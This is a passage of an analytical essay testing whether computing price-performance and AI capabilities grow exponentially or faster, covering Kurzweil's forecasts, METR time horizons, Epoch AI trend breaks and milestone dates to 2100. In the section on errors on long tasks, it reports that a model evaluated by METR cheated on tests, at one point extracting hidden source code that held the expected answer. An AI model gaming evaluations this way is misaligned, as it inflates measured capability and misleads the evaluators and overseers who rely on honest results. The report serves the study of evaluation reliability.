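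The chart is straighter partly because it begins with programmable computers and leaves out the slower progress of earlier machines, although Kurzweil writes that estimates for those machines extend the trend back to the 1880s. He still describes progress as accelerating and as having entered the steep part of the exponential curve, but neither description requires a rising growth rate. The feedback loop that he again gives as the cause does not require one either, since by itself it produces only plain exponential growth.

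His new figures still show a slight acceleration. In a 2024 talk transcribed by The Singju Post, he puts the best machine of 1939 at 0.000007 calculations per second per dollar and a recent Google computer at 130 billion. According to the book, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing in 2023 as in 2005. These figures imply that computing per dollar doubled every 19.5 months from 1939 to 2005 and every 16 months from 2005 to 2023.

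The formula gives almost the same doubling time for the first period, 20 months, but only 12 months for the second. It therefore predicts a gain of about 220,000-fold between 2005 and 2023, roughly 20 times the gain Kurzweil reports. Even the data most favorable to the double exponential show much less acceleration after 2005 than the formula predicts.

Kurzweil's recent growth rate of 68% a year is higher than the other estimates because his chart follows the best machine available at each date. The investor Steve Jurvetson takes a similar approach in *The Moore's Law Update for 128 Years* (2024), which extends Kurzweil's original chart. He also treats the trend as a straight line, with a total gain of 21 orders of magnitude in 128 years, or 46% a year. The latest leaders on his chart are AI chips, some of which are faster partly because they use 8-bit arithmetic. Everything Intel made in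 the past 15 years lies below the line.

### Energy efficiency

The number of calculations a computer performs per unit of energy also grew exponentially for decades, but then its growth slowed. In 2010, the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey showed that it had doubled about every 1.6 years since the 1950s, with very little deviation from the trend. Koomey and Samuel Naffziger re-examined the data in 2016 and found that the doubling time after 2000 was about 2.6 years. The gain per decade had fallen from about 80-fold to about 14-fold.

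The main reason is that around 2005, smaller transistors stopped needing proportionally less power. Until then, engineers could fit more of them on a chip without making it hotter.

AI chips have since improved somewhat faster than this slower trend. Rahman reports in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* that the efficiency of leading AI chips doubled every two years. Epoch AI's 2026 overview also gives 40% a year but equates it with a doubling every 2.7 years, which would be only 29%. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the energy efficiency of complete AI supercomputers grew 34% a year, almost entirely because of more efficient chips. All these rates are lower than those of the twentieth century.

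### Memory and disk storage

The doubling time for computer memory has lengthened in several steps, whereas double-exponential growth would have shortened it. For about 20 years, manufacturers introduced a memory chip with four times the capacity every three years, a doubling time of 18 months. Muehlhauser and Rieber cite a computer architecture textbook that puts the doubling time at two years after 1998 and four years between 2006 and 2010. The amount of memory a dollar buys also began to grow more slowly.

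Exponential growth lasted longer in hard disk storage. Matthew Komorowski, whose price data Muehlhauser and Rieber used, found that storage per dollar had doubled about every 14 months since 1980. In October 2011, floods in Thailand destroyed several disk factories and prices rose. Prices were still comparatively flat in 2014.

The slowdown outlasted the shortage caused by the floods, which suggests that disk technology itself was improving more slowly. The storage company Backblaze paid about 11 cents per gigabyte in 2009 and 1.4 cents in 2022, so its cost per gigabyte halved only about every four years.

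### DNA sequencing

The cost of reading a human genome has fallen faster than the cost of computing, but mostly in one short period. Kurzweil reports a decline of about 99.997% since his 2005 book, which averages out at a halving every 14 months. The US National Human Genome Research Institute tracked what its sequencing centers spent, and its figures show three distinct phases:

| Period | Cost per genome | Halving time |
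|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95 million to $7.1 million | 1.6 years |
| October 2007 to October 2011 | $7.1 million to $7,700 | 5 months |
| October 2011 to May 2022 | $7,700 to $525 | 2.7 years |

The sudden drop came when the centers replaced the Sanger method, which reads one piece of DNA at a time in each channel, with machines that read millions of pieces in parallel. Costs then declined more slowly than before the switch.

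If the 2007–2011 trend had continued, sequencing a genome would have cost less than one cent by 2022. Up to 2011, the cost data looked like strong evidence for accelerating growth, and a double exponential would have fitted them better than a single one. Kurzweil's idea that a new technology can take over and improve faster than the old one describes this episode well, but the faster growth lasted only about four years.

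### Neven's law

Hartmut Neven, who leads Google's quantum computing laboratory, proposed in 2019 that quantum computers were gaining on classical (ordinary) computers at a double-exponential rate, a claim known as Neven's law. He reached this conclusion after the computing power needed to simulate Google's newest quantum chip grew within a few months from a laptop to a large network of machines.

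The law combines two exponentials. The first comes from physics. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, and a full description of n qubits takes 2ⁿ numbers, so each extra qubit roughly doubles the work of a classical simulation. The second is the pace of engineering. If the number of usable qubits also grows exponentially, as n(t) = n₀ · e^(gt), the work of simulating them grows as

2^(n₀ · e^(gt))

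The work of simulating a quantum computer on a classical one grows double-exponentially if the number of usable qubits grows exponentially, but only exponentially if engineers add a fixed number each year. Qubit errors accumulate during a calculation, so lowering error rates matters as much as adding qubits.

Google tests the law mainly with random circuit sampling, in which a quantum computer runs a random sequence of operations and outputs bit strings that are very hard for a classical computer to reproduce. Google used 53 qubits for this in 2019, 70 in 2023 and 105 in 2024, so the number doubled in about five years. Three chips are too few to tell whether the number of qubits is growing exponentially or linearly.

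Google's estimates of its lead over classical computers do show acceleration. In 2023, it estimated that Frontier, then the world's fastest supercomputer, would need about six seconds to match the 2019 experiment and 47 years to match the 70-qubit one. In December 2024, it estimated 10²⁵ years for its 105-qubit chip, Willow. The estimated classical computing time rose by about 8 orders of magnitude in three and a half years and by 23 in the next twenty months.

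These estimates depend heavily on the classical methods available at the time. In 2019, Google said that its 53-qubit experiment would take a supercomputer 10,000 years. IBM soon replied that two and a half days would be enough, and by 2023 Google had cut its own estimate to six seconds. This revision, of more than 10 orders of magnitude, is larger than the gain from 2019 to 2023 that the estimates are meant to measure.

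The task also has little practical use, and researchers chose it because it is so hard for classical computers. For other problems, quantum computers may not have an exponential advantage over classical ones. For example, the best quantum method for searching an unsorted list takes about the square root of the number of steps a classical search needs. Adding qubits at an exponential rate would not make that advantage grow double-exponentially. In October 2025, Google reported that Willow had run a physics calculation about 13,000 times faster than a leading supercomputer could, and that another quantum computer could check the result. That speedup is far smaller than the estimates for random circuit sampling.

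## Whether recent AI trends are exponential or faster

AI systems have improved much faster than the chips that run them. The length of software task that leading systems can complete has doubled every four to seven months, while the price-performance of AI chips doubled about every 20 months. Progress sped up around 2024, which could reflect double-exponential growth, hyperbolic growth, or a single jump from one constant growth rate to another. The data don't yet show which of these happened.

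### How METR measures time horizons

METR rates an AI system by its time horizon, the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, and an AI system usually finishes several times faster.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score each one automatically. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Each AI system then makes six attempts at every task, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

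ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂(t)

Here p is the system's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. The constant α reflects the system's ability, and β reflects how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. When p is one half, the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β). METR then plots the logarithm of each leading system's horizon against its release date. The slope of a straight line fitted to the points gives the doubling time.

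A system with a two-hour horizon may still fail at two hours of ordinary office work. The people METR hires to time its tasks know as little about the background as a new employee would, so they probably take longer than someone familiar with the project. The system's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest. Horizons also vary greatly by type of work. METR (2026) reports that they are similar in mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use.

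### From seven months to four

METR first estimated in March 2025 that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It also tried a straight line and a hyperbola, but an exponential fitted much better than either.

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the trend:

| Systems included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Yearly growth, new tasks |
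|---|---|---|---|
| All since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The new figure for the whole period uses old estimates for the systems released before 2023. The estimated growth rate is higher when the data start later, which rules out a steady exponential but is compatible with a growth rate that rose once or one that keeps rising. Changing the tasks also steepened the trend, even though the systems were the same. The new tasks lowered the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%.

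Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the values in METR's data file as of October 2026, when the doubling time since 2023 was 129 days (95% confidence interval 104 to 158). The table shows some of them, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| System | Release | 50% horizon (hours) | 80% horizon (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 (2.7–10.4) | 0.8 (0.4–1.8) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 (5.3–60.6) | 1.2 (0.5–2.8) |
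| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 (3.1–12.8) | 0.9 (0.4–1.8) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 17.4 (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 (1.6–6.7) |

AI progress in 2026 was faster than the long-run trend predicted. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), doubling at the 2019–2025 rate would have put the longest time horizon at somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. In January, Cotra, a researcher who has since joined METR, forecast 24 hours to allow for a faster recent trend. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks.

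### Errors on long tasks

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, because only five of the 228 tasks take people that long. The interval for Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55.1 hours, which spans nearly a year of progress at the current doubling time. The human times are also uncertain, because METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the others.

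Statistical choices affect estimated time horizons more as AI systems approach the limit of what the test tasks can measure. METR (2026) reports that correcting one modelling mistake reduced the estimated horizons of recent systems by up to 20%, with less effect on older systems.

Cheating can affect the measured horizon much more. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model exploited flaws in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes, and METR considers none of these estimates robust. At the current doubling time, horizons would take about 19 months to grow from the lowest estimate to the highest.

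The growth rate is more reliable than the individual horizons, since an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend with the uncertainty in human times included. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. If better professionals attempted the harder tasks, which the public data can't rule out, those tasks would look too short and the true growth would be faster than METR's estimate.

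The relationship between task difficulty and human time also affects the shape of the trend. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how difficult each task was for AI systems and compared this with how long it took humans. Difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. A small gain in ability could therefore raise a system's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, while going from 30 minutes to five hours took a much larger gain, although both are tenfold increases.

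The leading systems passed through this easy range in 2023 and 2024, so part of the apparent acceleration in 2024 may come from the scale. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but the finding makes it risky to infer from METR's data alone that the underlying growth rate has changed.

### Epoch AI's search for a break

Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index measures progress without relying on how long tasks take humans. It combines results from many benchmarks by jointly estimating each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability. A model scores well if it succeeds on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as difficult if capable models do badly on it. The scale puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Like Elo points in chess, index points are roughly logarithmic, so steady gains in points correspond to exponential growth in a measure such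 as the time horizon.

In December 2025, Epoch AI reported that the rate of progress on the index had nearly doubled, from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. It started with 149 models released over four years and kept the 17 that had set a new record. It then fitted two straight lines that met at a break, and tried 5,000 possible dates for the break. The date that gave the smallest total squared error was 8 April 2024.

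The date is only approximate. When Epoch AI repeated the analysis on random resamples of the data, 90% of the break dates fell between March 2023 and August 2024, and the speed-up ranged from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold. The two-line fit scored better than a single line in about 80% of resamples on the BIC, the criterion that Nagy and colleagues used for their historical data. The same method applied to METR's time horizons gave a smaller speed-up of 40% in October 2024.

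Comparing a broken line with a straight one can't distinguish a jump from a smooth bend, as with the 1944 break in Nordhaus's data. Epoch AI didn't test a smoothly accelerating curve at the time, but its *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* did in April 2026. It compared eight curves, including an exponential and a hyperbola, on four measures of capability: the index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a combined mathematics score and WeirdML (a set of unusual machine learning tasks). For the logarithm of the time horizon, an exponential means that the horizon itself grows double-exponentially.

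Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted later results, which is a stricter test than how well they fit past data. It fitted each curve to the early results, measured the curve's errors over the following six months, then added one more result and repeated the process.

On three of the four measures, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, became common from late 2024. They brought a one-off jump in ability, followed by progress two to three times as fast. On the fourth measure, WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. This may be because WeirdML allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, but it also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models.

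So the best description up to April 2026 is a change from one exponential to a faster one, but this is not decisive, because several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted well on each measure. The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check answers and reward a model for correct ones during training. Progress on other kinds of work may not have accelerated as much.

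Progress may have sped up a second time since. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, using an internal version of Epoch AI's index, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). If the rate doubled around April 2024 and again around October 2025, and kept doubling every 18 months, the time horizon would grow double-exponentially. But two jumps are too few to establish such a pattern. Computing growth also jumped twice in the twentieth century without rising steadily in between.

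Forecasts soon differ greatly depending on the choice of curve. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reanalyzed METR's results and found that an exponential fitted about as well as three alternatives, two of which allow growth to accelerate. The exponential predicts, on average, a time horizon of one month in September 2028 and one of 125 years of human work in July 2032. If the logarithm of the horizon follows a quadratic curve instead, the dates are November 2027 and December 2029. The paper also tried a curve that reaches infinity, but the data contained almost no information about when.

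A METR researcher replied that the reanalysis left out systems released before 2023. The researcher expected a plain exponential and a curve that accelerates only slightly to fit the full record since 2019 best. Extending the reanalysis to the older systems later gave a similar overall result, though the data had a visible kink that no single smooth curve fit well.

### Why AI computing grows faster than chips improve

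The world's total AI computing capacity was doubling every seven months in January 2026, or growing 3.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The price-performance of AI chips, meaning the computing a dollar buys, grows 1.49-fold a year, so spending on chips must grow about 2.2-fold a year to account for the rest.

Training compute has also grown because training runs have become longer. Without that factor, it grew about 2.4-fold a year on Epoch AI's estimates, and dividing this by the improvement in price-performance gives a rough figure for the growth in spending:

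| Yearly growth factor | Price-performance | Spending | Length of run | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total AI computing capacity | 1.49 | 2.2 | – | 3.3 |
| Computing used to train a leading model | 1.49 | 1.6 | 1.53 | 3.6 |

The spending figures are plausible, although they are only implied by the others and the estimates cover different periods. Epoch AI reports that capital spending by the largest cloud companies quadrupled between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and early 2026, or grew by roughly 60% a year. This spending includes buildings and ordinary servers, so spending on AI chips could have grown faster as AI took a larger share.

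Multiplying exponentials gives another exponential, so none of this requires a double exponential. If the rates stay the same, then ten years from now capacity will still be doubling every seven months.

The growth of AI companies' revenue, which pays for the chips, has accelerated, but partly because the mix of companies has changed. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualized rate of 8-fold in the first part of 2026. Over the same period, OpenAI's revenue grew three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total rose, the combined growth rate moved towards Anthropic's, which would happen even if each company grew at a constant rate.

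Spending cannot keep growing at this rate for even two decades. Suppose spending on AI chips starts at 0.1% of world output, a deliberately low figure, and grows 2.2-fold a year while output grows by 3%. It would exceed world output after about nine years. If it grew by 60% a year instead, that would take about 16 years.

Training runs also can't keep getting longer indefinitely. If they started at 100 days and lengthened by 53% a year, they would last a full year after about three years, and ten years after about eight and a half. By the end of such a run, its chips and methods would be badly out of date.

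If AI spending instead settled at a fixed share of world output, nearly all growth in capacity would have to come from better price-performance. At current rates of improvement, capacity would grow by about 53% a year and double every 19 months instead of every seven. A forecast that extends the seven-month doubling time to 2100 therefore assumes that AI spending will keep growing faster than world output, or that price-performance will improve much faster than it does now.

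### The superexponential forecast in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, drew heavily on METR's time horizons. The group has called METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", as Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes. The scenario's timelines forecast gave substantial weight to superexponential growth, which it modelled by making each doubling of the time horizon take 10% less time than the one before.

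If the first doubling takes four months, the second takes 3.6 and the third 3.24. Infinitely many doublings then fit into a finite time:

4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months

After t months, the horizon has grown by a factor of

(1 − t/40)^(−6.6)

This is the standard hyperbolic formula with an m of about 6.6, not a double exponential. The table shows how soon the curve outgrows an ordinary exponential.

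| Number of doublings | Growth in time horizon | Months, if each takes four | Months, if each takes 10% less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024-fold | 40 | 26 |
| 20 | 1 million-fold | 80 | 35 |
| 30 | 1 billion-fold | 120 | 38 |
| No limit | Infinite | Never | 40 |

The forecast's case for faster-than-exponential growth was mostly conceptual. Each doubling of task length may require fewer new skills than the last. A worker who can manage a one-month project probably needs to learn little to manage a two-month one, while going from one day to two may take more. Also, an AI system that could do tasks of any length as well as people can would have an infinite time horizon. Exponential growth never reaches an infinite horizon, so if such a system is possible, growth must at some point become faster than exponential. The shorter doubling time since 2024 provided some empirical support.

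In a detailed critique in June 2025, the blogger titotal objected that the assumed curve largely determines the answer. If today's systems were a thousand times less capable on this measure, they would need ten more doublings to reach a given level, which would add 40 months at four months each. On the hyperbolic curve in the table, going from 20 doublings to 30 adds only three months. The forecast date therefore depends mainly on the 10% figure and the length of the first doubling, and hardly at all on the current state of AI. Titotal argued that neither past data nor theory gave enough reason to choose that curve.

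Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, accepted some of the criticisms and revised the model, but still considered superexponential growth plausible, partly because of the argument about infinite horizons. That argument is reasonable, and it implies that the time horizon would rise above its exponential trend before AI matches people on tasks of every length. But it doesn't establish when that would happen, or why the figure should be 10% rather than 2% or 20%.

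An infinite time horizon would also be less dramatic than an infinite amount of computing. A time horizon is measured in hours of human work, and it becomes infinite once a system succeeds at least half the time on tasks of every length. This could happen even if the system's ability improved at a steady rate.

Results since the forecast don't yet show whether growth is hyperbolic or exponential. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about one hour when Anthropic released it in February 2025. From that starting point, the hyperbolic curve gives about 15 hours for April 2026, and an exponential with a four-month doubling time gives about 10. METR's estimate for Mythos Preview that month was 17.4 hours, with an interval that includes both values. The older trend, with a seven-month doubling time, gives about four hours, which is below the interval. By the end of 2027, the hyperbolic and exponential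 curves would differ by a factor of about 700, so even crude measurements could distinguish them.

The claim that long tasks get easier per doubling can be tested more directly. If it is correct, each doubling of the time a task takes people should add less to its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian found this flattening for tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes, but beyond that, difficulty rose in nearly a straight line with the logarithm of human time. However, METR has few tasks longer than a working day, and the argument in *AI 2027* is mainly about tasks that take weeks or months. Testing it will require many more long tasks with measured human times. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

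## Computing milestones to 2100 at a constant growth rate

If the computing power that a dollar buys keeps growing at its recent rate of 49% a year, $1,000 will buy the equivalent of one human brain around 2038 and of all human brains around 2096. Kurzweil's formula gave 2023 and 2049 for these milestones. The 2038 and 2096 dates assume that the growth rate stays constant for decades and that physics permits the resulting levels of computing power.

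Growth by a constant percentage adds the same number of orders of magnitude every year. The waiting time for a milestone is therefore the number of orders of magnitude still missing, divided by the number gained per year:

years = log₁₀(target ÷ starting level) / log₁₀(1 + growth rate)

At 49% a year, price-performance gains 0.173 orders of magnitude a year, or a factor of ten every 5.8 years.

The targets come from *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, which estimates the computing power of one human brain at 10¹⁶ calculations per second (cps) and that of the human race, assuming ten billion brains, at 10²⁶ cps. Buying the same computing power for one cent instead of $1,000 requires price-performance to improve by another five orders of magnitude.

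### Kurzweil's growth rate held at its level in 2000

The simplest test of how much the acceleration matters is to follow Kurzweil's formula up to 2000 and hold the growth rate constant after that. In 2000, the formula gives 10^9.4 cps per $1,000, and its exponent is rising by 20.4 × ln(3.4) / 100 = 0.2497 a year, which is growth of 78% a year.

One brain-equivalent for $1,000 is then 16 − 9.4 = 6.6 orders of magnitude away. Dividing by 0.2497 gives 26.4 years, so the milestone arrives in 2026. The other dates follow in the same way:

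| Milestone | Target (cps per $1,000) | Orders of magnitude above 2000 | Date at constant 78% | Date on Kurzweil's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One brain for $1,000 | 10¹⁶ | 6.6 | 2026 | 2023 |
| One brain for one cent | 10²¹ | 11.6 | 2046 | 2037 |
| All human brains for $1,000 | 10²⁶ | 16.6 | 2066 | 2049 |
| All human brains for one cent | 10³¹ | 21.6 | 2087 | 2059 |

At the constant rate, the milestones are 20 years apart. This rate delays the first milestone by only three years but the last by 28.

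Actual progress has been slower than even the constant rate. At the prices of late 2025, one brain-equivalent cost about $110,000.

Some of Kurzweil's forecasts also amount to a constant growth rate. In *A singularity q + a*, a set of questions and answers about his book, Kurzweil (2005) says the power of information technology doubles about every year, or "a factor of a thousand in ten years". He expects $1,000 to buy one brain-equivalent by 2020, three years earlier than in the book's appendix, and about a thousand by 2030, which fits one doubling a year. At that rate, $1,000 would buy the equivalent of all human brains in 2053, four years later than the formula gives, despite the earlier start.

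### Starting from the chips of 2025

A forecast made now can start from the observed level, which was about 9 × 10¹³ 16-bit calculations per second per $1,000 at the end of 2025, based on Epoch AI's figures. One brain-equivalent requires 111 times as much, or 2.05 orders of magnitude more. At 0.173 orders of magnitude a year, that takes 11.8 years from the start of 2026. The equivalent of all human brains is 12.05 orders of magnitude above the 2025 level and takes 69.6 years. The table also gives the dates for both ends of Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for the growth rate, 36% and 66% a year.

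| Growth from the end of 2025 | One brain for $1,000 | One brain for one cent | All brains for $1,000 | All brains for one cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% a year | 2035 | 2058 | 2081 | 2103 |
| 49% a year | 2038 | 2067 | 2096 | 2124 |
| 36% a year | 2041 | 2079 | 2116 | 2154 |

Kurzweil's last milestone, all human brains for one cent, falls outside this century even at the fastest of these rates.

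The interval covers only the uncertainty in fitting a trend to twelve quarters of data, and growth was very uneven over those quarters. Chips bought in 2024 offered 23% more performance per dollar than chips bought in 2023, and chips bought in 2025 offered 91% more than those bought in 2024. If performance per dollar kept growing by 23% a year, $1,000 would buy the equivalent of all human brains in 2160. At 91% a year, it would do so in 2069.

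Longer records give some reason to stay near or below the middle. Epoch AI's slower trend since the early 2010s, 32% a year on a different measure, gives 2043 for one brain and 2126 for all human brains. Philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) provides a rough check on the 49%. It puts Nvidia's V100 chip at about 10¹⁴ operations per second for about $10,000, or 10¹³ per $1,000. Reaching 9 × 10¹³ from there in a little over five years requires growth of about 50% a year, before adjusting for inflation.

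Kurzweil's recent figures, which follow the best machines, are more favorable. He told Science Friday that the latest point on his chart was 135 billion calculations per second (cps) per dollar. If that figure is for 2023 and growth continues at his 2005 to 2023 rate of 68% a year, $1,000 will buy 10¹⁶ cps in the early 2030s and 10²⁶ cps around 2076. The second date is still 27 years later than the formula predicted.

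The next table gives the levels at the start of 2050 and 2100 under each assumption. One assumption starts from the level that Kurzweil's formula gives for 2000 and continues the formula's average twentieth-century growth rate, 39% a year.

| Assumption | cps per $1,000 in 2050 | cps per $1,000 in 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's formula | 4.1 × 10²⁶ | 2.3 × 10⁵⁸ |
| 78% a year from the formula's level in 2000 | 7.6 × 10²¹ | 2.3 × 10³⁴ |
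| 39% a year from the formula's level in 2000 | 4.0 × 10¹⁶ | 6.3 × 10²³ |
| 66% a year from the end of 2025 | 1.7 × 10¹⁹ | 1.7 × 10³⁰ |
| 49% a year from the end of 2025 | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ | 5.9 × 10²⁶ |
| 36% a year from the end of 2025 | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ | 6.9 × 10²³ |

At 49% growth a year, $1,000 buys about 130 brain-equivalents in 2050 and about 60 billion in 2100. The formula's figure for 2100 is about 31 orders of magnitude higher.

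### The Singularity date of 2045

Kurzweil's date for the Singularity also rests on price-performance, so the same method applies to it. In the reconstruction by AI Impacts, the argument has four numerical steps:

1. The world will spend at least $10¹² a year on computing by 2030.
2. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ cps.
3. A trillion dollars is a billion times $1,000, so a year's spending will then buy 10³⁵ cps.
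4. All living human brains together manage about 10²⁶ cps, so each year's new computers will be a billion times as powerful.

The second step is earlier than Kurzweil's formula predicts. The formula gives 2.4 × 10²⁴ cps per $1,000 for 2045 and doesn't reach 10²⁶ until late 2048. A trillion dollars in 2045 would therefore buy about 24 million times the capacity of all human brains, and it would take nearly four more years to reach a billion times.

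The table below keeps spending at a trillion dollars a year and changes only the price-performance.

| Assumption | cps from $1 trillion in 2045 | Multiple of all human brains | Date of the billion-fold threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's formula | 2.4 × 10³³ | 24 million | 2049 |
| 78% a year from 2000 | 4.3 × 10²⁹ | 4,300 | 2066 |
| 66% a year from the end of 2025 | 1.4 × 10²⁷ | 14 | 2081 |
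| 49% a year from the end of 2025 | 1.8 × 10²⁶ | 1.8 | 2096 |
| 36% a year from the end of 2025 | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 0.3 | 2116 |

At recent growth rates, a trillion dollars of chips in 2045 would provide roughly as much computing power as all human brains combined, by Kurzweil's estimate. He expected the world to reach that point in the early 2030s. At 49% a year, the computing power available for that sum in 2045 would still have to be nearly 600 million times greater to meet his threshold for the Singularity.

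His assumption about spending has held up much better. Epoch AI's quarterly figures add up to AI chip sales of $39 billion in 2023, $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, in 2025 dollars. If sales kept growing at the latest rate, 63% a year, they would pass a trillion dollars in 2029. These figures count only AI chips, while Kurzweil's trillion dollars covered all computing.

Spending might rise well beyond a trillion dollars. At 49% growth in price-performance, every tenfold increase in spending brings the threshold forward by 5.8 years. Spending a hundred trillion dollars a year, close to the size of today's world economy, would move it from 2096 to 2084.

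Extrapolating total chip production gives a much earlier but impossible date. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity that companies add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. The AI chips sold in 2025 had a combined speed of about 1.5 × 10²² 16-bit operations per second, or 1.5 million brain-equivalents. If annual production kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would match all human brains around 2035 and reach a billion times that around 2058.

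Price-performance would improve only 1.49-fold a year, so spending would have to grow 1.68-fold a year to make up that factor of 2.5. Spending would reach about $28 trillion a year by 2035, roughly a quarter of today's world output, and tens of thousands of times today's world output by 2058. Growth in production may already be slowing further, but Epoch AI finds that the evidence isn't statistically significant and that the slowdown may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

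AI Impacts also objects that Kurzweil compares a year's production of computers with all existing brains, when he should count all the computers in use. It suspects that this makes little difference, and a simple calculation supports this. With constant spending and 49% annual growth in price-performance, each year's chips have 1.49 times the total computing power of the previous year's. Even if no chip ever wore out, all the chips in use would have only 1 / (1 − 1/1.49), or about three, times the computing power of the latest year's production. Counting them all would bring the threshold forward by less than three years.

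### Small differences at first, enormous ones later

Removing the acceleration from Kurzweil's formula hardly changes the first milestone because the two curves start in 2000 with the same level and the same slope. They separate only as the growth rate on the formula's curve rises. Write r for the slope in 2000 (0.2497 orders of magnitude a year), g for the yearly rise in the growth rate (0.0122) and s for the number of years since 2000. The gap in orders of magnitude is

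(r/g) · (e^(gs) − 1 − gs) ≈ ½ · r · g · s²

The approximation on the right holds for the first few decades, when the gap roughly quadruples each time the number of years since 2000 doubles. After that, the gap grows even faster. The exact gap is 1.2 orders of magnitude in 2026, 4.7 in 2050 and 24 in 2100.

Dividing the gap in levels between the two curves by the growth rate gives the delay. In the 2020s, computing on either curve grows tenfold every three or four years, so a gap of about one order of magnitude means a delay of only a few years. When the formula reaches 10³¹ in 2059, the constant-rate curve is nearly seven orders of magnitude behind and takes another 28 years to reach the same level.

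The same reasoning applies to two constant rates, although the gap in orders of magnitude then grows in proportion to time instead of its square. By 2040, growth of 66% a year gives a result only about 4.5 times as high as growth of 49%, which is less than the difference between some chips on sale in the same year. By 2100, the result is about 3,000 times as high. An error in the growth rate also changes every waiting time by the same proportion. Across Epoch AI's interval, the first milestone, 2.05 orders of magnitude away, takes 9 to 15 years to reach, and the third, 12.05 orders of magnitude away, takes 55 to 90.

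A mistake about the starting level is much less serious, since it shifts all dates by the same number of years. Google's TPU v6e offers about 2.6 times as much performance per dollar as the average purchase, and starting from that chip makes every milestone 2.4 years earlier at 49% growth. Counting each bit as a separate calculation, which is very generous to Kurzweil, raises the starting level 16-fold and makes every milestone seven years earlier. In that case, $1,000 would buy the equivalent of all human brains in 2089.

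### An error of a factor of 100 in the brain estimate

The size of a brain-equivalent is far more uncertain than the speed of a chip. Kurzweil's claim that such errors hardly matter depends on the fast growth in his formula. Making up for a 100-fold underestimate takes about six years on his formula around 2023, eight years at a constant 78% a year, 11.5 years at 49%, and 15 years at 36%.

| Estimate for one brain (cps) | Milestone for $1,000 | Kurzweil's formula | 78% from 2000 | 49% from the end of 2025 |
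|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | One brain | 2017 | 2018 | 2026 |
| 10¹⁶ | One brain | 2023 | 2026 | 2038 |
| 10¹⁸ | One brain | 2029 | 2034 | 2049 |
| 10¹⁴ | All human brains | 2044 | 2058 | 2084 |
| 10¹⁶ | All human brains | 2049 | 2066 | 2096 |
| 10¹⁸ | All human brains | 2053 | 2075 | 2107 |

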